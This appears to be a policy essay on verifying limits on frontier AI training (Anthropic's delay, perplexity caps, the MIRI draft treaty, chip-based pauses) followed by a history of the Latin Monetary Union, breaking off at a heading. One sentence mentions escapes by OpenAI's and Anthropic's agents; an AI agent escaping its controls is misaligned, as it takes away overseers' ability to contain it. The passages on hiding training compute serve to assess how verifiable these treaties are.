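Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require AI companies to host evaluators who have the same access as an employee. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that he gave better security and alignment as the reasons and said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

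Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This somewhat supports Dean and Larsen's argument about liability, since a critic found the same claim more persuasive when Anthropic could be penalised for lying.

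The harm from the delay is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time.

Audited disclosures would show what Anthropic did with the chips, though they could not prove what it had originally planned. If the share of chip time spent on capabilities stayed at, say, 66% through December, the company had moved the chips from pre-training to experiments and was building up the unused methods that Lifland warns about. If that share fell while safety work and serving customers grew, the delay had slowed capabilities research too.

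Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Outsiders can't check this promise today. An auditor with Dean and Larsen's database could partly check it, because each entry for internal use names the model and any research jobs it launched.

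Amodei would rather legislation block the training or release of models above set capability levels, unless safety has improved to match, than limit the compute that companies use for capabilities. Lifland replies that such a rule still depends on compute records, because a company without permission to train could train on chips the regulator can't see.

### Perplexity as a rival unit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on limits for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not trained on and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

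L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower L means better prediction. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities is e⁻ᴸ, which makes Pachocki's figures easier to read:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
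| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had met a concrete safety goal, such as better monitoring of what a model is doing. Pachocki did not name the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

One real advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better algorithms. A company that learns to train the same model with half the operations looks more restrained in a compute report, but its perplexity stays the same. If it then uses the saved compute to train a stronger model, its perplexity falls. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

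But perplexity doesn't reflect most of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own graph, though they came out nearly three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, when its progress came largely from reasoning and other post-training.

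Companies' scores are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief says in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One cause is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative logarithms add up to 200. If one model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the effect of training data, since a model trained on more code will predict code better.

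Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because the test text is a snapshot of the company's private code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An auditor could instead run every company's pre-trained models on the same passage, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it. This would be much simpler than classifying millions of research jobs. But the auditor could test only the models that companies presented, and would need compute records to check for others.

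A common limit also carries legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat an agreement between rival developers to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Companies that agreed on a shared perplexity limit or compute cap would therefore probably need the government's involvement. According to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders have not explained what role they want the government to play. A company that publishes its own figures or delays its own training run makes no agreement with a rival, so it can act without waiting for Congress.

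## Proposed treaties that would limit training compute

Rival companies that agree to slow down risk an antitrust case, but governments could set a common limit by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Its drafters belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone shows how to develop it safely. The drafters think this could take decades.

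### The limits in the MIRI draft

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated total in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download.

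The draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's weights. Unlike the European annex, it doesn't count the operations that generate synthetic data, so a developer could use an old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to write training text for a new one trained with less than 10²⁴. The treaty's technical body could block this for runs above 10²² FLOP, because those runs may use only methods on an approved list.

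### Registering clusters above 16 H100s

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

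Private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger sites and use them remotely, because inspectors can't watch thousands of buildings. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and factories it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s at 40% utilisation delivers:

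16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The cluster would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds). It would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which shortens these times to about a week and two years, respectively.

The limit on further training is easier to break. The same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks under the drafters' assumptions. Someone could download a powerful model and use hardware exempt from the treaty's registration requirement to train it past the limit.

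An owner could also buy 100 such clusters for about $50 million and put them in 100 buildings. Together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, or somewhat longer if they exchanged data over ordinary internet connections. The draft counts chips that work on a joint task as one cluster wherever they are, and it restricts research into training on scattered chips. But an inspector who visited one of the buildings would see only a cluster small enough to be legal.

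### Inspections, sanctions and withdrawal

The Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would rank above it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the consensus rule would let the United States or China, but no other country, block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

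Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend on what each was prepared to do alone. Each would receive all the technical body's information and run its own verification. A party with "credible evidence" that another was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions and visa bans, except in emergencies. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action, but the United States and China could each veto an adverse finding about their own actions. A false alarm could lead to an attack before anyone had inspected the site.

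Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that was leaving to race for more advanced AI would have no reason to comply. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months, well before the notice expired. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

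### How strict should the limit be?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the draft with three other proposals from 2025 that set limits in FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would forbid it only above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of the largest known run, and require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more.

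A limit of 10²⁷ operations would allow every model known today. It would also be much easier to verify than the MIRI limit, because breaking it would take a thousand times as much computing. Under any of these proposals, verifiers would have to check declared sites and search for undeclared ones.

### Checking declared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six methods, or "layers", each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all the layers in use.

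| Layer | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Potentially everything the chip runs |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Some could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware | Parts of the model, code or data |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with repeating some of the work | Researchers still need ways to spot faked work | How busy the site is, plus the code and data for the repeated work |
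| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the employee knows |
| Staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | Whatever staff reveal, including unrelated secrets |
| National intelligence | In use for other treaties | Whatever an agency can obtain, without the host's consent |

The third layer works like an audit. A data centre declares its jobs and saves copies of each model during training. Inspectors choose a segment of training between two saved copies, rerun it on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same weights. They then add up the compute for all declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate based on the site's power use.

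The comparison matters because a site can hide work by understating its utilisation. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40% utilisation but their owner declared only customer work at 20%, the undeclared work would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. To catch this, inspectors need to know how much power a given job should use on a given machine, which researchers haven't yet worked out well enough.

To protect secrets, the trusted cluster could report only whether the results matched. Each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the cluster, since it would hold valuable code and data. Power meters reveal fewer secrets, but by themselves they can't show which model a chip is training. The methods that need the least new technology depend most on people. A whistleblower programme costs little, but members of a small, loyal team might never report anything.

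*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten verification methods. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, these are mostly tools that governments already have, such as satellites, electricity records, financial intelligence and inspections. They are better at finding chips than at showing what the chips compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also includes cameras, devices on and around chips, and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Unlike the other two papers, it proposes slowing the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running one, so slow cables can make a site useless for training but still able to serve customers. An inspector can check a cable without seeing any code, but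 better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard.

The six layers are designed to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation deliver about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's limit. A larger site could exceed that limit over a weekend, and inspectors would then have to detect a much smaller irregularity.

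### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get stricter. They find that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site needs about 10 megawatts of power and a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look more ordinary, but they can still do a lot of training:

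| Hidden H100s at 40% utilisation | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Unusually large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Hard to conceal |

Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since a hidden site would probably have to be large enough to see. They can do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could break in a month. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

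Purchase records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, analysts could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, which gives a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Under a treaty, tax offices and police could trace more of these chips, because businesses normally declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes.

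Those records are much less useful if the government itself is hiding the chips, because it controls the tax office and the police. A rival would have to rely on its own spies, defectors and records from foreign suppliers. The draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers would help most in this situation. The search would also get easier with time. If the technical body tracked every new chip, nobody could add to the hidden stock, and the old chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

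### What a FLOP buys after better algorithms

A fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year, the time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work that 10²⁵ does today is:

t = ln 10 / ln g

At threefold annual gains in training efficiency, a tenfold improvement takes 2.1 years. If progress sped up to sixfold a year, it would take 1.3 years. A model trained within the limit would match today's largest known run, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after 5.7 years at the slower rate or 3.5 years at the faster one.

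The limit on unregistered clusters would weaken at the same rate. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two and a half years a single H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. Inspectors would then have to find individual chips, and a few years later perhaps home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that inspectors could interview them and follow many of their careers. But a handful of people with ordinary computers can develop an idea, and one idea, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. The drafters concede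 that small research groups might go unnoticed.

A shortage of compute might slow research more reliably than a ban. Researchers need many experiments to find out which ideas work, and the treaty would limit the larger ones. The threefold rate comes from years when companies were buying chips as fast as they could, so progress under a treaty would probably be slower, though nobody has measured by how much.

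### Who could lower the limit?

The draft lets the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Other countries can make recommendations but have no vote.

This veto tends to weaken the limit over time, because better algorithms allow the same number of FLOP to produce a stronger model each year. A government that wants stronger models can therefore get them by blocking every proposal to lower the limit, without having to raise it. Negotiators could reverse this by having the limit fall every year unless both powers agreed to cancel the reduction. But if algorithms then improved more slowly than expected, the limit would forbid harmless work, and either power could block a correction.

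Governments would also find each reduction harder to accept than the original limit. Lowering the registration threshold from 16 H100s to eight, which the drafters think might become necessary, would cover more universities and small companies. Countries without a strong model of their own would have a more fundamental objection, because companies that trained models with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty could keep selling access to them, while everyone else would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP for as long as the treaty lasted. To attract members, the draft would give parties access to chips that it would deny to outsiders.

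### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed relying less on reporting and more on chip design. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. The pause would last about ten years, according to a Nautilus interview with two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. It would require both the United States and China to take part.

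Limiting training through chip design is plausible because a chip can be good for inference and poor for training, as Nvidia's H20 was. Inference skips the weight adjustments that take most of the arithmetic in training. A GPU uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity when it generates text, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). Manufacturers could therefore cut a chip's arithmetic capacity substantially without slowing text generation much. There is a limit, though, because processing a long document takes much more arithmetic than generating a short reply.

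A more drastic design builds one model's weights permanently into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas. It runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second per user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had tested this independently when AI Central wrote. At 8 billion parameters a chip, a model with 400 billion would need about 50 chips. Companies have had little reason to buy such chips while better models keep replacing old ones, but a pause would remove that problem.

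Inspectors would have much less to do once inference-only chips had replaced the others. They could examine a chip's design and watch a few factories without needing to know what every data centre was computing. Until then, they would still have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. The proposal would therefore still need the hardest parts of the MIRI draft, but only for a limited time.

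Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* accepts that inspectors might never detect a small model trained on one computer. But it argues that a cheater who wanted to go well beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have to commandeer hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra.

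That is a good argument at the start of a pause, but it weakens as algorithms improve. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s delivers about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, a quarter of the largest known run. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after 3.4 years, a year of training on the same cluster would be equivalent to ten times that run. Mint acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training efficiency improves. A ten-year pause would probably require much slower progress in algorithms or a very thorough search for old chips.

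### Would the United States and China agree?

Sceptics doubt that either government would take part. Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and Holliday says political will may be the hardest part of the plan. The American limits on chip rentals have since added to the distrust.

The United States would also give up a large advantage. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. An American government that expected this lead to bring military superiority would see a pause as a concession to China. China might gain more from a verified pause than from a race it was losing, though it would have to stop building the chip industry meant to free it from American controls.

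Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. They argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from any other technology. This argument would persuade only leaders who believe the estimate. Holliday expects that an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure could quickly change what leaders consider reasonable.

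Critics also fear that chip registers, monitored researchers and a two-member council would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse them, but think it would be worse for a few people to control a superintelligence. That comparison assumes that, without a treaty, someone would build one. A person who thinks superintelligence is far off would see a treaty as imposing surveillance now for protection that might not be needed for decades.

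A limit on training also leaves existing models unrestricted. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models did not obviously pose enough danger to need strict controls, but they warned that a treaty would have to monitor inference too if developers trained more dangerous models first. The escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have since shown that existing models can do harm. A treaty signed today would leave those models in use, and inference-only chips, if regulators approved them, could run the models very efficiently.

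Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency. Their early steps include hotlines between American and Chinese officials and an exchange of the locations of large data centres. Sharing locations would reveal little, because satellites can already find most sites above 10 megawatts. Each government could check the other's list against its own intelligence and learn how honestly its rival reports before either accepted a limit.

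## The Latin Monetary Union: shared coins and the gain from issuing too many

In 1865 France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland agreed to accept one another's coins, limit how much small silver each could issue, and tell each other every year how much they had minted. The British press called the arrangement the Latin Monetary Union, and Greece joined in 1868. Governments made a profit on every small coin they issued, so each had a reason to exceed its limit.

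### The convention of 1865

The four countries already used coins modelled on the French franc, and people spent them across borders. Then Switzerland and Italy separately reduced the silver in their small coins. Traders began taking neighbouring countries' coins, which contained more silver, to Swiss mints for recoining, according to Chest of Books' *The Latin Union*. In April 1865 French public offices stopped accepting Swiss coins, and Belgium called for a conference.

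The resulting treaty, *Convention du 23 décembre 1865*, fixed the weight, diameter and purity of every gold and silver coin. Gold coins and the large silver five-franc piece were 90% pure, and smaller silver coins were 83.5% pure. Public offices in each country had to accept the other members' gold coins and five-franc pieces without limit, and their smaller silver coins up to 100 francs per payment. Private individuals and banks could refuse foreign coins, as could the Banque de France, which issued France's banknotes but had private shareholders.

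Each country could issue small silver coins worth up to six francs per inhabitant. That came to 239 million francs for France, 141 million for Italy, 32 million for Belgium and 17 million for Switzerland. A government also had to take back its small coins from the other countries and pay for them in gold or five-franc pieces. The convention did not require governments to take back the five-franc pieces in the same way, and this omission later caused a long dispute.

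Any member could weigh a coin and assay it (test a sample of its metal for purity). A one-franc coin was allowed to differ from the standard by up to five parts per thousand in weight and three in fineness. A country's total issue was much harder to check. The convention required governments to report their issues every year, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a mint. A coin minted above the limit was identical to a lawful one, so neither its date nor an assay could expose it. A foreign bank could count the coins that reached it, but not those still in the country that made them.

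The convention also left out paper money. Flandreau (1995), in *Monnaie commune, décentralisation, et inflation*, explains that France and Belgium each had one bank that issued notes, while Italy and Switzerland had several competing banks, which made any simple common rule impossible. Leaving notes out also seemed safe, because if a bank stopped exchanging its notes for metal, their value would fall and foreigners would get rid of them.

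### The profit on a small coin

Seigniorage is the profit an issuer makes when a coin's face value exceeds the cost of its metal. A one-franc coin weighed 5 grams. At the old fineness of 0.900 it contained 4.5 grams of silver, and at 0.835 it contained 4.175 grams:

(4.5 − 4.175)/4.5 ≈ 7.2%

At the official price of silver, the metal in the new coin was worth about 93 centimes, so the government earned about 7 centimes on each franc before minting costs. The lower silver content was meant to stop people from exporting the coins or melting them down. Switzerland suggested putting the profits in a common reserve to back the coins, but the governments decided to keep the money.

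Suppose an Italian spent one of these coins in Lyon. The shopkeeper received 93 centimes' worth of silver for goods priced at a franc, but lost nothing as long as the French tax office accepted the coin at face value and Italy would take it back. In the meantime, Italy had in effect borrowed 7 centimes without interest. If the tax office stopped accepting the coin, the shopkeeper bore the loss.

Flandreau sets out a model by the economists Casella and Feinstein of why such a union should produce too much money. Let π be the rate of inflation, c what a government buys with newly issued money, and k the size of its economy's demand for money. A country with its own currency has

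π = c/k

In a union of n countries, prices rise everywhere at the same rate:

π = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

If four equal economies share a currency, a government that issues more gets everything the new money buys but suffers only a quarter of the inflation it would have caused alone. Each government therefore issues more than it would with its own currency, and all four end up worse off.

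### Italy's paper money

In May 1866, shortly before the convention took effect, Italy allowed its main bank to stop exchanging notes for metal. Filocamo (2016), in *Per un bilancio dell'Unione Monetaria Latina*, describes a government with a large deficit, a war with Austria approaching, and French creditors asking for their money back. The bank could now print notes and lend them to the state.

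Italy's paper notes lost value against metal. Suppose 100 francs in silver cost 110 lire in paper. A silver lira spent in Italy bought only one paper lira's worth of goods, but in France it still bought a full franc's worth. Small silver coins therefore flowed to the other members, mostly France, and paper replaced them in Italy.

Filocamo points out that Italy broke no rule by doing this. The government could finance its deficit by issuing more notes while keeping its silver within the limit of six francs per head. The other members received the coins that Italy no longer needed. Even an accurate count of Italian silver could therefore be a poor measure of how much money Italy was creating.

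The union took more than a decade to respond. An arrangement tied to its 1878 convention, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, extended the limit on Italy's small silver coins to include its notes below five francs. These were the only notes that competed with the coins, and the limit now applied to the combined total. Italy had to take its coins back from abroad and could put them into circulation only in exchange for those small notes.

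A new Italian government objected to taking the coins back. By then the Banque de France had collected 90% of the Italian small silver circulating abroad, according to *The Latin Monetary Union Experience (1865‒1926)* (Barbaroux, 2022). The bank agreed to pay Belgium, Switzerland and Greece for the coins they held and let Italy repay it later with interest. The problem returned, and in 1893 the members stopped accepting Italian small silver altogether. According to another paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Italy also had to report its new issue of small state notes and the coins it had deposited to back them.

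The convention let each country issue coins of cheaper metals, and Filocamo writes that several other members did so when the limit on silver left them short of small change.

### The Pope's silver

The clearest case of over-issue came from the Papal States, which never joined the union. In 1866 they replaced their currency with a lira that matched the franc, and a year later they applied for membership. French public offices and the Banque de France accepted papal coins while the application was pending, although nothing obliged them to.

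In late 1869, when the Papal States were close to admission, the French learned that Cardinal Antonelli, who managed the Pope's finances, had ordered the minting of 25 million lire in small silver coins. The Papal States' limit would have been 3 or 4 million. At a profit rate of 7.2%, the gain on 25 million was about 1.8 million lire.

France broke off the talks, and the bank and the Treasury stopped accepting the coins at face value. The Treasury offered 91 centimes per lira, close to the value of the silver. Some bankers offered 95, because they could ship coins to Rome for about 1% of their value and spend them there at face value. Much of the silver returned to the Papal States, while French holders lost 5 to 9 centimes on every lira. Antonelli promised to respect the limit in future, but the French finance minister did not believe him. Italy annexed the Papal States in 1870.

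Flandreau treats the episode as proof that the union could discipline a cheat without a central authority. The discipline worked well in this case, but France had made no promise to the Pope. French public offices could not lawfully have refused a member's small silver coins in the same way.

### The fall of silver

Until 1873 anyone could take silver to a mint in the union and have it made into five-franc pieces. The system, known as bimetallism, treated one gram of gold as equal to 15.5 grams of silver. It worked as long as market prices stayed close to that ratio. Germany decided in 1871 to move from silver to gold, and in late 1873 it began selling its silver in large amounts. The price of silver fell, so people could profit by having it minted and exchanging the coins for gold.

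A five-franc piece contained 22.5 grams of silver. At the London prices that Filocamo gives, that silver was worth less almost every year:

| Year | Price of silver (francs per kg) | Silver in a five-franc piece | Gap below face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official price | 222.22 | 5.00 francs | 0% |
| 1873 | 216.63 | 4.87 francs | 3% |
| 1876 | 194.04 | 4.37 francs | 13% |
| 1879 | 186.79 | 4.20 francs | 16% |
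| 1885 | 177.46 | 3.99 francs | 20% |
| 1887 | 162.86 | 3.66 francs | 27% |

The members closed their mints to private silver, so only governments could now earn this profit. In January 1874 they met to set yearly quotas. Italy, heavily in debt, asked for a larger quota than the others wanted to allow, and argued that the convention gave them no right to refuse Italian coins.

The Banque de France had that right and had used it in late 1873 to refuse large payments made entirely in new five-franc pieces from the Milan mint. The French Treasury still had to accept the coins, but its cash flow was only about 23 million francs, against nearly 2 billion in the bank's reserves, so Italy could not get many coins into France without the bank's consent. The banks of France and Belgium approved the 1874 quotas for only one year, so Italy had to bargain again the next year.

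The quotas seem to have held. Italy's ordinary quota in 1874 was 40 million francs out of 120 million for the four founders, which matches its one-third share of the small-silver limit. It also won an exceptional 20 million that year. By Filocamo's figures, it minted 60 million in 1874 and 50 million in 1875, equal to its quotas, and 53.9 million in the next two years together, against a quota of 54 million. In 1878 the members agreed to suspend the minting of five-franc pieces, although Italy's figures include a further 20 million in 1879. Pieces already in circulation kept their face value.

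### The price of leaving

By 1885 France held many more Belgian, Italian and Swiss five-franc pieces than those countries held French ones. If the union had ended, France would have been left with coins whose silver was worth a fifth less than their face value. France demanded that every member promise to buy back its own coins. The resulting liquidation clause, quoted in *Currency Unions and Heterogeneous Trade Effects* (Timini, 2017), required each member to redeem its five-franc pieces from the others at "the nominal value of the coins" if the union broke up.

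Belgium preferred to let the coins return gradually through trade, and its delegates walked out. Belgium came back within weeks on easier terms. According to the Belgian government's account, reproduced by Unionisme.be, Belgium would repay half of the surplus France held, and the other half would return through trade. Repayments to Switzerland had a separate cap of six million francs.

The clause made leaving costly, and the cost rose as the price of silver fell. If a member had 200 million francs of its five-franc pieces abroad, leaving in 1885 would have meant paying 200 million for silver worth about 160 million, a loss of about 40 million. In 1887 the loss would have been about 53 million. A member could postpone the loss by staying. A paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives makes this argument openly and adds that a recovery in the price of silver might cancel the losses altogether.

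No member ever paid under the clause, and the union lasted another four decades. By then it did little except avoid the cost of dissolving. Henry Parker Willis, who published a history of the union in 1901, thought the 1885 treaty had really abolished it and replaced it with a new league.

During the First World War the members suspended the exchange of notes for metal, and gold and silver coins went out of circulation. Silver then poured into Switzerland, where the currency was stronger, much as Italian coins had flowed to France after 1866. Switzerland broke the union's rules to protect itself and then made the other members take their coins back. The union formally ended on 31 December 1926, on Belgium's initiative.

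### The story about Greece

In 1908 the union's members stopped accepting Greek small silver in their own countries, according to Barbaroux's list of the union's reforms. They had done the same to Italy in 1893, and both countries remained members. The scholarly accounts do not support the popular story that Greece debased its coins and that the other members expelled it in 1908. Filocamo mentions no Greek debasement and, citing the historian Luca Einaudi, writes that neither Greece's weak public finances nor its exports of small coins caused the union much trouble, because the amounts were small.

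### Cheating or the price of silver?

Many writers have blamed the union's troubles on governments exploiting one another. Filocamo reports that Einaudi called Italy a free rider and criticised the lack of a central bank. Einaudi (2000) also argues in *‘The Generous Utopia of Yesterday Can Become the Practical Achievement of Tomorrow’* that the end of bimetallism and the spread of banknotes made monetary unions harder to manage.

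Flandreau rejects the idea that the union issued too much. Casella and Feinstein's model assumes that other countries must accept whatever a member issues. If they can refuse, the extra money stays at home, the issuer suffers all the inflation, and the gain from cheating disappears. Flandreau puts the five-franc quotas for 1874 to 1877 at 419 million francs, in a money stock of about 10 billion. The economist Léon Walras estimated that stopping prices from falling in the 1870s would have taken about a billion francs of new silver, so by that measure the union issued too little.

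His argument is convincing for new five-franc pieces after 1873. It is weaker for older coins, since France ended up with a large surplus of foreign silver, and it does not cover Italy's notes, which were worth far more to Italy than the coins. Filocamo estimates Italy's seigniorage on five-franc pieces from 1873 to 1879 at 17.5 million lire, less than 1% of the two billion Italy had already borrowed by May 1866.

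Trade figures also suggest that silver caused most of the damage. *The Latin Monetary Union and Trade* (Timini, 2025) estimates that membership raised trade between members by about 30% until 1873, and that the effect faded to nothing by the end of the decade. Italy's notes and the Pope's coins both came before 1873, so neither had destroyed the benefit. Earlier studies found a smaller effect or none, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

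Bimetallism would have failed even if every member had been perfectly honest, because the cheap silver came from outside the union and the official ratio made it profitable to bring in. Belgium and Switzerland had asked for a gold-based union in 1865, but France, which had a large stock of silver coins, refused. A gold-based union would have avoided the crisis over five-franc pieces, but Italy's paper money would still have driven its small silver coins across the border.

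## The gold standard and Bretton Woods

For most of the century before 1971, the world's leading currencies rested on a promise to exchange money for gold. Anyone entitled to the gold could test the promise by asking for it, whereas nobody outside a country's mint could verify how many coins it had struck for the Latin Monetary Union. Governments usually broke the promise openly, by refusing to pay. But in the 1960s Britain published misleading figures for its reserves because it feared that the true ones would start a run on the pound.

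### What each system required

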